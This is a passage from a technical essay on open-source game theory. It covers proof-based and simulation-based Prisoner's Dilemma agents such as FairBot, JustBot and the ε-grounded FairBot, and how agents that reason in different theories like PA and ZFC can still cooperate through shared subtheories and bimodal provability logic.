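The same theorem leaves a gap in what modal agents can say about safety, which Barasz and colleagues illustrate with a program called JustBot. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates *with FairBot*:

[JustBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

FairBot cooperates with X under the same condition as JustBot, so the two are behaviourally equivalent. Their code differs because FairBot has to obtain its own text by quining, whereas JustBot contains FairBot's text as a constant.

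No modal agent can exploit JustBot. Suppose JustBot cooperates with a modal agent M. Then PA proves that M cooperates with FairBot, and since PA is sound, M does. By the theorem, M treats JustBot as it treats FairBot, so M cooperates with JustBot too.

A program that inspects its opponent's code can easily exploit JustBot. Let E cooperate if its opponent's code is exactly FairBot's and defect otherwise. PA proves that E cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with E. But E defects against JustBot and gets 3 points, leaving JustBot with 0. FairBot gets 2 against E because both cooperate.

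Two programs that make the same move against every opponent can still differ in whether they are exploitable, because exploitability also depends on how opponents respond to a program's text. FairBot is safe because its proof search uses the same text that its opponent reads.

A programmer could write JustBot by accident. If a FairBot stores its own source code as a constant, and somebody adds a comment to the program without updating the constant, the edited program tests how opponents treat the original program. This does less damage than the same mistake in CliqueBot, because the edited FairBot and the original still cooperate with each other, but E can now exploit the edited program.

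### Is there only one FairBot?

People have come up with FairBot in different ways. The blog post *Is there only one FairBot?* compares three definitions, using p for the agent's own cooperation and q for its opponent's.

| Definition | The agent cooperates if and only if PA proves that … | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Barasz and colleagues | the opponent cooperates | p ↔ □q |
| Slepnev, in 2010 | both players make the same move | p ↔ □(p ↔ q) |
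| James Payor | if PA proves that the agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates | p ↔ □(□p → q) |

All three rules are equivalent. Substituting □q for p in Slepnev's rule turns the right-hand side into □(□q ↔ q), which implies □(□q → q) and so, by Löb's theorem, □q. Conversely, if PA proves q, then by D3 it proves □q, and therefore □q ↔ q. So □q is a solution, and since solutions are unique up to provable equivalence, an agent that follows Slepnev's rule is a FairBot. Similar reasoning works for Payor's rule.

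The choice of definition can still make cooperation easier to prove. Two agents that follow Slepnev's rule in the same theory satisfy p ↔ □(p ↔ q) and q ↔ □(p ↔ q). Since p and q are equivalent to the same sentence, PA proves p ↔ q immediately, and both agents cooperate. Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* allows the programs to have different proof systems and length limits, so its argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem.

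Payor's rule comes with a lemma that can take the place of Löb's theorem, which the post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* presents.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

1. PA ⊢ φ → (□φ → φ), by propositional logic.
2. PA ⊢ □φ → □(□φ → φ), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. PA ⊢ □φ → φ, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ), from line 3 by D1.
5. PA ⊢ φ, from line 4 and the assumption.

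The proof needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence. The post estimates that cooperation proofs based on the lemma are about a third as long as those that first prove Löb's theorem. It also applies the lemma to groups. Let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates", and suppose each agent cooperates if and only if PA proves □E → E. Then E is equivalent to □(□E → E), so by the lemma everyone cooperates. The post states this result for three agents, which may use different proof systems.

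*Is there only one FairBot?* finds many versions of the same agent and asks whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter who worked on the question with the language model Claude answered that this is true of formulas without a □ inside another □, but not in general.

If an agent's formula has no nested boxes, its move can depend only on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, whether PA proves that the opponent defects, and whether PA is inconsistent. That leaves four unexploitable possibilities: ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥, and □q. Agents with the formulas ⊥ and □⊥ never cooperate.

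The formula □q ∧ ¬□⊥ describes a FairBot with an added precaution, which is to defect if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the precaution never applies. But two copies of this agent defect against each other, because a proof that either cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against it for the same reason. The agent with the precaution is the simplest of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot, whose later members make cooperation depend on increasingly strong consistency statements. For any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the family after which it reaches mutual cooperation with no member.

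Formulas with nested boxes give genuine alternatives to FairBot. The commenter's example has the formula □□q, meaning that it cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable because PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. Like FairBot, it defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this about FairBot, but to prove it about the new agent, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. PrudentBot requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates with FairBot and defects against the new agent.

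FairBot and the new agent still cooperate with each other. Let p be the statement that the new agent cooperates and q the statement that FairBot cooperates. Then p ↔ □□q and q ↔ □p, so p ↔ □□□p, and the solution is again ⊤.

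## Cooperation based on simulating the opponent

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. CopyBot is the simplest program of this kind:

```
CopyBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It does not use proofs, so its author does not have to choose between PA and ZFC. It needs only a compiler to deal with a C++ opponent, not an arithmetical definition of C++. Extra spaces and comments in the opponent's code make no difference, because they do not change what the opponent does. The method also works on programs that nobody can analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, which is easy to run but may be impossible to prove anything about.

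When CopyBot plays a copy of itself, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever returns a move. Two FairBots avoid this regress because a proof does not have to follow the chain of calls, as a simulation does, and Löb's theorem supplies a finite proof. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld notes that CopyBot would work if the players submitted their programs in turn. A player who knew that the opponent had already submitted CopyBot would do best to submit a program that cooperates with it. If both players submit at the same time, however, both may choose CopyBot.

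### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress by adding a little randomness. His program is the *ε-grounded FairBot*, where ε is a small probability:

```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return opponent(EpsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each call either returns C at once or makes one further call. With probability 1, some call eventually returns C, and every earlier call in the chain returns the same move, so both players cooperate. The two programs can use different values of ε, and one of them can use ε = 0, so CopyBot and an ε-grounded FairBot cooperate.

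The two programs have to agree on the move that ends the chain. If both defected with probability ε instead of cooperating, the defection would pass up the chain and both would defect. If one program ends the chain with C and the other with D, each cooperates about half the time.

The probability of exactly k nested simulations is (1 − ε)^k · ε, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.01 the average is 99. Half of all runs use 68 or fewer, but about one in a hundred uses more than 458.

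DefectBot can exploit the random cooperation. With ε = 0.01, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0 points against DefectBot one time in a hundred and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 0.99, which is 0.01 less than it would get by always defecting, and DefectBot's average is 1.02. Lowering ε to 0.001 cuts the loss to 0.001 but raises the average number of simulations to 999. Filan thought this was wasteful, since the proof that two FairBots need does not get longer in this way. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise that the calls only pass a move along, and skip them.

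An opponent might also defect only some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability q. The simulation is a fresh run of the same program on the same input, so it also returns D with probability q, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)q. The opponent's average payoff is then

2 − (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is at most 1/2, the opponent gains nothing by defecting, and two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. (With Oesterheld's slightly different payoffs, the limit is 2/3.) The ε-grounded FairBot gets 2 − (1 + ε)q on average, which is at least 1 − ε.

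This calculation depends on the simulated opponent reading exactly the same code as the real one. The blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that avoids nested calls by running its opponent against CooperateBot instead. An opponent can recognise CooperateBot's code, cooperate in the test and defect in the real game. JustBot is exploitable in the same way because it also checks how the opponent treats some other program.

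Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The random cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to the previous round. The same construction turns any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program that is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

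### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

With three players, a program may need to predict what both of the others will do. If it simulates both of them with probability 1 − ε, each call leads to 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. For ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so calls multiply faster than they end. Let h be the probability that the process ever ends. The process ends if the first call returns at once or if both of its simulations end, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% for ε = 0.01.

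In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by fixing in advance when all the simulations end. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. If that is the very first number, the program moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs on lists with one or more numbers removed from the front. They all reach the same stopping number, so every branch ends. The program then treats the simulated moves as the earlier rounds of a repeated game and responds to them. It must also store each simulation's result for reuse, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

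The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether all the players receive the same list. If they do, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than their threat point. This includes everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem except payoffs exactly at a threat point. The players do not need identical code, but they must agree on a source of random numbers and on ε. Oesterheld tells Filan that the programs still halt if the players choose different values of ε, but the match is then no longer equivalent to a repeated game.

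If each player has a private list, some outcomes can't be achieved. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one pirate runs off with the gold, she gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them have hired lawyers, in which case all three get 9. The other two can therefore deter her only if they hire lawyers at the same time.

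Suppose she defects with probability 3/4. Her program can make this choice using a random number that stays the same in all the simulations any one opponent runs, so either all of those simulations show her defecting or none do. Each opponent then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what she actually does. Even if both hire lawyers whenever they detect it, she gets 10.75 on average, which is more than 10. If they respond by defecting instead, she still gets about 10.66.

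Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no *simulationist* programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. A program is simulationist if it uses the other players' code only by running it, and runs it only on the players' programs or on other simulationist programs. Without the second condition, a program could learn about an opponent's text by running the opponent against a program that inspects that text. The proof also assumes that the programs halt whatever moves the others make, which rules out looping forever as a punishment. It is not yet known exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain with private randomness.

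The Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem. With the payoffs used here, a player starts with 1 point, loses 1 by cooperating, and gains 2 if the opponent cooperates. Each move contributes separately to the total, so correlation between the players' random choices does not change their expected payoffs. For games with this property, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that private randomness is enough to sustain all feasible payoffs above the threat points, including those of the lopsided equilibrium in which one player gets 1.2 points and the other 2.4.

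Sometimes it helps to simulate the opponent more than once. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 2 keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 sends the money only if a simulation shows player 2 returning the $4. Player 2 then gets (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average, which is $2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning the $4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to show player 2 returning the $4, player 2 gets (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than $2. Player 1 can run these simulations safely because player 2's program does not simulate anyone.

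### One player simulates and the other searches for proofs

Oesterheld proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that an ε-grounded FairBot and FairBot_T cooperate when they play against each other. Let A be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot_T" and B the sentence "FairBot_T cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot".

1. T ⊢ □_T A → B.
2. T ⊢ B → A.
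3. T ⊢ □_T A → A.
4. T ⊢ A.

Line 1 holds because FairBot_T cooperates if T proves A. Line 2 follows from the code of the ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies FairBot_T's move, so if B is true, the result is C either way. Line 3 combines the first two lines, and line 4 follows by Löb's theorem. Since T proves A, FairBot_T finds a proof and cooperates, so the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

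Two FairBots with different code each respond to what is provable about the other, so both halves of their proof contain a □. Line 2 here has no □ because the simulator responds to what its opponent actually does. Oesterheld remarks that playing against an ε-grounded FairBot is therefore like playing against a copy of oneself. The proof here also involves only one theory. The same simulator cooperates with FairBot_PA and with FairBot_ZFC, and its author doesn't need to know which theory the opponent uses.

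The proof also does not use ε > 0, so even CopyBot cooperates with FairBot_T. Their interaction does not cause an infinite regress, because FairBot_T reasons about CopyBot's code without running it.

Löb's theorem must hold for T, and T must be able to prove lines 1 and 2 from the two programs' code. The two programs cooperate even if T is unsound, as FairBot_T and its copy do. Oesterheld uses PA and mostly ignores limits on proof length.

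The proof must also handle probability, which PA has no axioms about. Oesterheld treats a randomised program as a deterministic one with an extra input, an infinite string of random bits. For ε = 1/128, the program cooperates if the first seven bits are all 0 and otherwise runs its opponent. Sentence A then states that the program outputs C on every string of bits. The proof of B → A in T needs only two cases, strings that start with seven zeros and strings that do not. FairBot_T's cooperation does not depend on a proof that two ε-grounded FairBots halt with probability 1, which would be harder to prove.

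The note also covers two other proof-based programs, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. CIMCIC cooperates if PA proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against an ε-grounded FairBot, this implication follows directly from the code, without Löb's theorem. PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but an ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, or 99% for ε = 0.01. With a higher θ, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε.

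### Halting instead of soundness

As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a successful simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does. If the program is randomised, the proof covers only one string of random bits. FairBot_T can also use proofs that do not follow the run step by step, but its safety then depends on T being Σ1-sound. An ε-grounded FairBot does not need this assumption, but it gets 0 against a defector with probability ε.

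A program that simulates its opponent to the end will loop forever if the opponent does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* leaves the payoffs undefined in such cases. A FairBot with a bounded proof search would instead find no proof that the opponent cooperates, and would defect.

A time limit would stop the loop, but it can also prevent cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which copies its opponent's move but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. BudgetBot can run out of time against an ε-grounded FairBot. It can also run out of time against a FairBot with a large proof budget, because it has to run that opponent's whole proof search. If it does, a sound theory cannot prove that BudgetBot cooperates, so FairBot defects too, even though both programmers wanted their programs to cooperate.

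## When the two agents reason in different theories

An ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with both FairBot_PA and FairBot_ZFC because it only has to run them. Two FairBots that use different theories have a harder task, since each must prove something about a search through the other's theory. Call them FairBot₁, which searches for proofs in T₁, and FairBot₂, which searches in T₂, and write □₁ and □₂ for □_T₁ and □_T₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Their code gives

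A ↔ □₁B and B ↔ □₂A.

The proof for two FairBots in PA does not carry over directly. Suppose T₁ is PA and T₂ is ZFC, and we run the argument in ZFC. If ZFC proves A ∧ B, then it proves A, so FairBot₂ finds a proof and cooperates, which gives B. To get A, we would need a proof of B in PA, but we only have one in ZFC, which might use infinite sets in a way that PA can't reproduce. So this reasoning does not establish □₂(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), which we need to apply Löb's theorem.

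### A theory inside both theories

Running the argument in a theory that both agents' theories contain solves this problem. Barasz and colleagues state this solution without proof in a remark after their proof for two FairBots. They require a theory S in which Löb's theorem holds. T₁ and T₂ must both prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove that they do. The proof here adapts their argument for PA and makes explicit that S must also prove the relevant facts about the two programs' code.

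**Shared-subtheory theorem.** Let S be a theory for which the diagonal lemma and D1–D3 hold. Suppose that:

- T₁ and T₂ prove every theorem of S;
- S ⊢ □_S φ → □₁φ and S ⊢ □_S φ → □₂φ, for every sentence φ;
- S ⊢ □₁B → A and S ⊢ □₂A → B.

Then FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ cooperate with each other.

1. S ⊢ □_S B → □₁B and S ⊢ □_S A → □₂A, by the second condition.
2. S ⊢ □_S B → A and S ⊢ □_S A → B, from line 1 and the third condition.
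3. S ⊢ □_S(A ∧ B) → (□_S A ∧ □_S B), by D1 and D2.
4. S ⊢ □_S(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. S ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem for S.
6. T₁ ⊢ B and T₂ ⊢ A, by the first condition.

FairBot₁ searches for a T₁-proof of B and cooperates because, by line 6, one exists. FairBot₂ cooperates because there is a T₂-proof of A.

Line 2 is the starting point of the earlier proof, with S in place of PA. That proof used only half of FairBot's definition, that FairBot cooperates *if* PA proves its opponent does. A FairBot with a stronger theory also cooperates whenever S proves its opponent does. It may cooperate in other cases too, but this doesn't affect the argument.

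Lines 1 to 5 concern what S proves, but line 6 concerns what the two searches will find, so it requires that T₁ and T₂ actually contain S. The second condition guarantees this if S is Σ1-sound. Whenever S proves φ, it also proves □_S φ by D1, and therefore □₁φ. Since □₁φ is a Σ1 sentence and S is Σ1-sound, □₁φ is true, so T₁ proves φ. The same argument applies to T₂.

S appears in neither program. FairBot₁ searches for proofs in T₁ and FairBot₂ searches in T₂, and neither programmer has to choose S or tell the other about it. This is an advantage over comparing normalised code, which requires the programmers to agree on a normaliser beforehand. Here their theories only need a suitable common part, and they may well choose such theories without having heard of each other.

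### PA against ZFC

For FairBot_PA and FairBot_ZFC, S can be PA itself. The parts of the conditions about T₁ = PA then hold trivially, apart from the fact about FairBot_PA's code. What remains is to show that PA proves

□_PA φ → □_ZFC φ.

ZFC's language has no symbols for numbers or addition, so □_ZFC φ has to mean that ZFC proves the translation of φ into set theory, with 0 as the empty set and n + 1 as n ∪ {n}. "For every number n" becomes "for every n in ω", where ω is the set of all natural numbers. Addition becomes repeatedly adding 1, so x + y = z becomes "there is a function f on {0, …, y} such that f(0) = x, f(n + 1) = f(n) + 1 for every n below y, and f(y) = z". We translate multiplication in the same way, as repeated addition. The words "and", "or", "not" and "if" stay as they are.

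FairBot_ZFC therefore searches for a ZFC-proof of the translation of A. Since A is about a computation, the translation describes the same computation, with finite sets representing numbers.

Now take any proof in PA. It is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A simple procedure turns it into a proof in ZFC:

1. *The basic axioms.* PA has only a few axioms besides induction. Write out a ZFC-proof of each one's translation, once and for all.
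2. *The induction axioms.* There are infinitely many of these, so we can't treat them one at a time, but the same ZFC-proof works for all of them. Let ψ be any property that arithmetic can express, and suppose that 0 has it and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. In ZFC, form the set {n ∈ ω : ψ(n)}. It contains 0, and it contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. Since ω is the smallest set with these two features, the set is all of ω, so every number has the property. To get the proof for a particular ψ, insert its translation into this text.
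3. *The other lines.* The rules of logic still work after translation. If φ and φ → ψ have become theorems of ZFC, for example, then so has ψ. Steps that involve quantifiers need a few extra lines, which show that the sets in question belong to ω.

PA can prove that this procedure always works, by induction on the number of lines in the original proof. This requires no axioms about infinite sets, which PA lacks, because a ZFC-proof is a finite text even when it mentions infinite sets, and PA only has to prove that one finite text can always be turned into another. The principle is well known among logicians. *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics* (Becker, 2025) includes it in the logic of the pair PA and ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The principle also holds for PA and ZFC, because adding that axiom to ZF can only add theorems.

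PA does not prove the stronger claim that whatever ZFC proves is true, or even that ZFC is consistent. The argument doesn't need either. In this match it runs as follows:

1. PA ⊢ □_PA B → A, from the code of FairBot_PA.
2. PA ⊢ □_ZFC A → B, from the code of FairBot_ZFC.
3. PA ⊢ □_PA A → □_ZFC A, by the translation of proofs.
4. PA ⊢ □_PA A → B, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □_PA(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 4.
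6. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem for PA.

FairBot_PA can use this proof with one extra step, from A ∧ B to B. FairBot_ZFC can use the proof's translation into set theory, with one extra step from A ∧ B to A. The translated proof needs the set ω, but it doesn't use any fact about numbers that ZFC can prove and PA can't.

Either search may find a different proof first. For instance, once FairBot_ZFC has returned C, a complete record of its run is also a PA-proof of B. But the two programs can't both rely on such records. A record of a program's run includes the proof the program found, so it must be longer than that proof, and two proofs can't each be longer than the other. At least one of the programs must therefore find a proof that doesn't follow the other's run step by step, and Löb's theorem provides one.

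The two FairBots cooperate with each other but respond differently to an agent that cooperates with every opponent if PA is consistent and otherwise defects against every opponent. PA is consistent, so this agent always cooperates. ZFC proves that it does, so FairBot_ZFC cooperates with it. PA cannot prove this, so FairBot_PA defects and gets 3 points. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so FairBot_PA+1 also cooperates. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* gives FairBot_PA+1 as another example of an agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself but is not equivalent to FairBot_PA.

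### Theories that contradict each other

The theorem does not require T₁ and T₂ to be compatible. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) and one that uses PA+1. The two theories contradict each other on whether PA is consistent.

Here S is again PA. Both theories consist of PA plus one more axiom, so every PA-proof is also a proof in each of them. PA proves this and the facts about the two programs' code. By the theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, and both agents cooperate. The proof uses neither of the added axioms, on which the two theories disagree.

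Call the first theory U, as before. In this particular match, there is also a shorter route to cooperation:

1. U ⊢ □_PA ⊥, because this is U's extra axiom.
2. U ⊢ □_PA+1 A, because PA+1 contains PA, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.
3. U ⊢ B, from the code of FairBot_PA+1.
4. PA ⊢ □_U B, because PA can check the proof in lines 1 to 3.
5. PA ⊢ A, from the code of FairBot_U.

PA+1 contains PA, so it proves A too, and both programs find the proofs they are searching for. The argument works without Löb's theorem because U proves that FairBot_PA+1 cooperates with *everyone*, including DefectBot. This claim is false, and an agent that acts on proofs in U is not safe to submit. The example therefore shows that incompatible theories don't prevent cooperation, but it is a rather easy case.

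In a harder example, both theories are Σ1-sound. Let T₁ be PA plus the axiom "PA is Σ1-sound", and let T₂ be PA plus the axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound". T₁ is sound. T₂ has a false axiom but, as shown earlier, is still Σ1-sound. The theories contradict each other, yet both FairBots are unexploitable. The shortcut no longer works, because both theories are consistent and a Σ1-sound theory cannot prove a consistent theory inconsistent. The theorem still applies with S = PA, so the FairBots cooperate.

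Mathematicians disagree about some axioms, such as the continuum hypothesis (CH), which states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. ZFC neither proves nor refutes CH, if ZFC is consistent. A FairBot that uses ZFC + CH and one that uses ZFC + ¬CH can cooperate through either PA or ZFC. This disagreement is milder than the previous two because both theories prove exactly the same sentences of arithmetic, and therefore the same things about what programs do. By contrast, PA+1 and PA + ¬Con(PA) prove opposite things about a program that searches the proofs of PA for a contradiction.

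### Groups with several theories

The same argument works for any number of agents. Suppose there are n of them, and agent i cooperates if and only if its theory Tᵢ proves that all the others cooperate. Let Aᵢ be the sentence "agent i cooperates", and let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates", A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ. Let S satisfy the conditions of the theorem for each Tᵢ.

1. S ⊢ □_S E → □_S(all agents other than i cooperate), for each i.
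2. S ⊢ □_S E → □ᵢ(all agents other than i cooperate), because S proves that Tᵢ contains S.
3. S ⊢ □_S E → Aᵢ, from the code of agent i.
4. S ⊢ □_S E → E, since line 3 holds for every i.
5. S ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem for S.

Each agent's theory contains S, so each agent finds the proof it needs. For example, five agents using PA, ZFC, PA+1, PA + ¬Con(PA) and ZFC + CH will all cooperate, with PA as the shared theory S. The proof hardly gets longer as the group grows, because the agents can all rely on proofs in S and none has to reason about what a second agent can prove about a third.

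However, every agent in the group must meet the condition in line 3. If one member is a CliqueBot, it defects because the others are not copies of it. A FairBot in the group whose theory is Σ1-sound then cannot prove that all the others cooperate, so it defects as well.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* handles different theories in another way. For three agents it defines a joint box:

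□_E φ = □₁φ ∧ □₂φ ∧ □₃φ.

So □_E φ means that all three theories prove φ. The agents follow the group version of Payor's rule with □_E in place of PA's box, so agent i cooperates if and only if Tᵢ proves □_E E → E. This formula says that if all three theories prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does cooperate. Payor's lemma then gives E, as it does with a single theory.

Payor's lemma requires slightly weaker assumptions about the theories than the shared-subtheory theorem does. The post assumes that all three theories contain PA. So whenever PA proves a sentence, the three theories prove it too, and PA can prove this by checking the three proofs. The lemma needs only this and D2 for each theory. PA does not have to prove the general statement that every theorem of PA is a theorem of T₁, T₂ and T₃.

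The joint box is the provability statement of a theory. With two agents, this theory is T₁ ∩ T₂, whose theorems are the sentences that both T₁ and T₂ prove. A proof in T₁ ∩ T₂ is a pair of proofs of the same sentence, one from T₁ and one from T₂, so a program can check it. According to the post, if each theory adds finitely many axioms to PA, one can also write axioms for T₁ ∩ T₂ by joining the sets of added axioms with "or".

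For PA+1 and PA + ¬Con(PA), this recipe gives PA plus the axiom "Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA)". The extra axiom is a tautology, so the common part of these two theories is exactly PA. For PA and ZFC, the common part is also PA, since ZFC proves everything that PA proves.

A commenter on the post pointed out that some theories have infinitely many axioms, and that joining infinitely long sentences with "or" does not produce a sentence. He suggested choosing finitely many axioms from each theory, joining those with "or", and doing this for every such choice. Another commenter replied that the joint box doesn't need axioms, because an intersection has the properties that the lemma uses.

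T₁ ∩ T₂ is the largest theory that could serve as S. With this choice, the theorem's second condition holds by definition, because □_S φ is □₁φ ∧ □₂φ. One still has to check that Löb's theorem holds for the joint box. D1 and D2 carry over easily from the separate boxes, but D3 requires more, because T₁ must prove facts about what T₂ proves, and vice versa.

### Provability logics with two boxes

Since the 1980s, logicians have studied how two provability predicates interact. GL, the logic of a single provability predicate, is the same for PA, ZFC and every other reasonable theory. Japaridze and de Jongh, in *The Logic of Provability*, call this a drawback in a sense, because GL cannot distinguish between theories with very different properties. GL also cannot describe a match between FairBot_PA and FairBot_ZFC, because the match involves both theories at once.

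The basic logic with two boxes is CS, named after Tim Carlson and Craig Smoryński. It contains the rules and axioms of GL for each box separately, and two mixed principles:

□₁φ → □₂□₁φ and □₂φ → □₁□₂φ.

If T₁ proves φ, then T₂ proves that T₁ proves φ, and the same holds with T₁ and T₂ swapped. As with D3, these principles hold because "T₁ proves φ" is a Σ1 sentence. They do not require either theory to prove that the other's theorems are true. For example, PA proves that ZFC proves certain sentences that PA does not prove. According to Becker, CS is part of the logic of every pair of theories that contain elementary arithmetic, a fairly weak fragment of PA.

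The mixed principles supply the missing D3 for the joint box, which says that if both theories prove φ, then each theory also proves that both prove φ. The nine-line proof of Löb's theorem therefore works for the joint box, and the rules of CS are enough to prove that two FairBots with different theories cooperate.

One can also find the outcome by solving an equation, as with modal agents in a single theory. Substituting B ↔ □₂A into A ↔ □₁B gives

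A ↔ □₁□₂A.

Sierra Miranda and Studer (2026), in *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics*, prove a lemma that covers equations of this form. In CS, the equation p ↔ □ᵢφ(p) has the solution □ᵢφ(⊤), obtained by replacing p with "true" inside the box. They use the lemma for a purely logical purpose, but it applies directly to the FairBots, where it gives □₁□₂⊤. This is provable because every theory proves ⊤. Löb's theorem for the joint box also shows that any two solutions are provably equivalent, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome.

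The same lemma also solves matches whose outcome depends on the theories. Suppose FairBot₁ plays against an OppositeBot that cooperates if and only if T₂ proves that its opponent defects. If p means that FairBot₁ cooperates, then p ↔ □₁□₂¬p, and the solution is □₁□₂⊥. So FairBot₁ cooperates exactly when T₁ proves that T₂ is inconsistent. If T₁ is PA and T₂ is ZFC, or the reverse, FairBot₁ defects. If T₁ is PA + ¬Con(PA) and T₂ is PA, FairBot₁ cooperates with an opponent that defects, because T₁ proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

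Most natural pairs of theories satisfy more than CS. If T₂ contains T₁ and this is provable in T₁, the pair also satisfies □₁φ → □₂φ. For PA and ZF, Carlson found a still stronger logic, and Franco Montagna reached the same logic independently with a different interpretation in mind. It adds to CS the principle

□₂(□₁φ → φ).

With T₁ = PA and T₂ = ZF, this means that for each sentence φ of arithmetic, ZF proves that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. ZF therefore proves, for any given opponent, that FairBot_PA will not cooperate while the opponent defects. For some opponents, PA cannot prove this.

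Japaridze and de Jongh note that any two sound theories have this same logic if the second proves □₁φ → φ for every φ. PA and ZF are one such pair. Another consists of PA with induction restricted to formulas of some fixed complexity, and full PA. So if two agents' rules use only these two boxes and each other's moves, their match has the same outcome for every such pair of theories.

The logic can change even when the only difference is one added axiom. *Bimodal logics for extensions of arithmetical theories* (Beklemishev 2014, first printed in 1996) covers natural pairs such as ZFC and ZFC + CH. The pair PA and PA+1 follows different rules, because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent but does not prove □_PA φ → φ for every φ. Becker counts nine such logics that logicians have studied, all decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell which formulas they prove. Nobody has classified all the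 possible ones. This doesn't matter for FairBots, since their cooperation already follows from CS.

For some pairs, nothing beyond CS holds. Smoryński constructed two such theories by adding finitely many axioms to PA. Beklemishev later found two provability predicates for PA whose joint logic is CS. Both predicates correctly describe which sentences PA proves, but PA cannot prove in general that a sentence provable according to one predicate is provable according to the other. Japaridze and de Jongh describe such predicates as independent and note that these examples are artificial, since they rely on intricate self-reference. Two FairBots built on Beklemishev's predicates would share all their theorems, but PA would not prove that they do. They would still cooperate, because the proof for the joint box uses only CS.

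## How little the two theories need to share

Most of the examples so far use PA as the shared theory S, but PA is much stronger than necessary. S only has to satisfy the derivability conditions and prove a few facts about the two programs and their theories.

### Elementary arithmetic is enough

Elementary arithmetic, or EA (also written IΔ₀+exp), has PA's basic axioms, a symbol for 2ˣ with its usual rules, and induction only for properties whose quantifiers are bounded, as in "for every x below y". EA is much weaker than PA. For instance, PA proves that for every n there is a tower of n twos (2, 2², 2 to the power 2², and so on), but EA doesn't.

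EA still proves the basic facts about proofs. *On Shavrukov's non-isomorphism theorem for diagonalizable algebras* (2021) lists the derivability conditions that hold in EA for every theory T that extends it, as long as T's axioms have a simple enough description. That paper covers only Σ1-sound theories, but *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) uses the same conditions and assumes only that T is consistent. So Löb's theorem holds for EA, and EA can also serve as a base for reasoning about unsound theories such as PA + ¬Con(PA).

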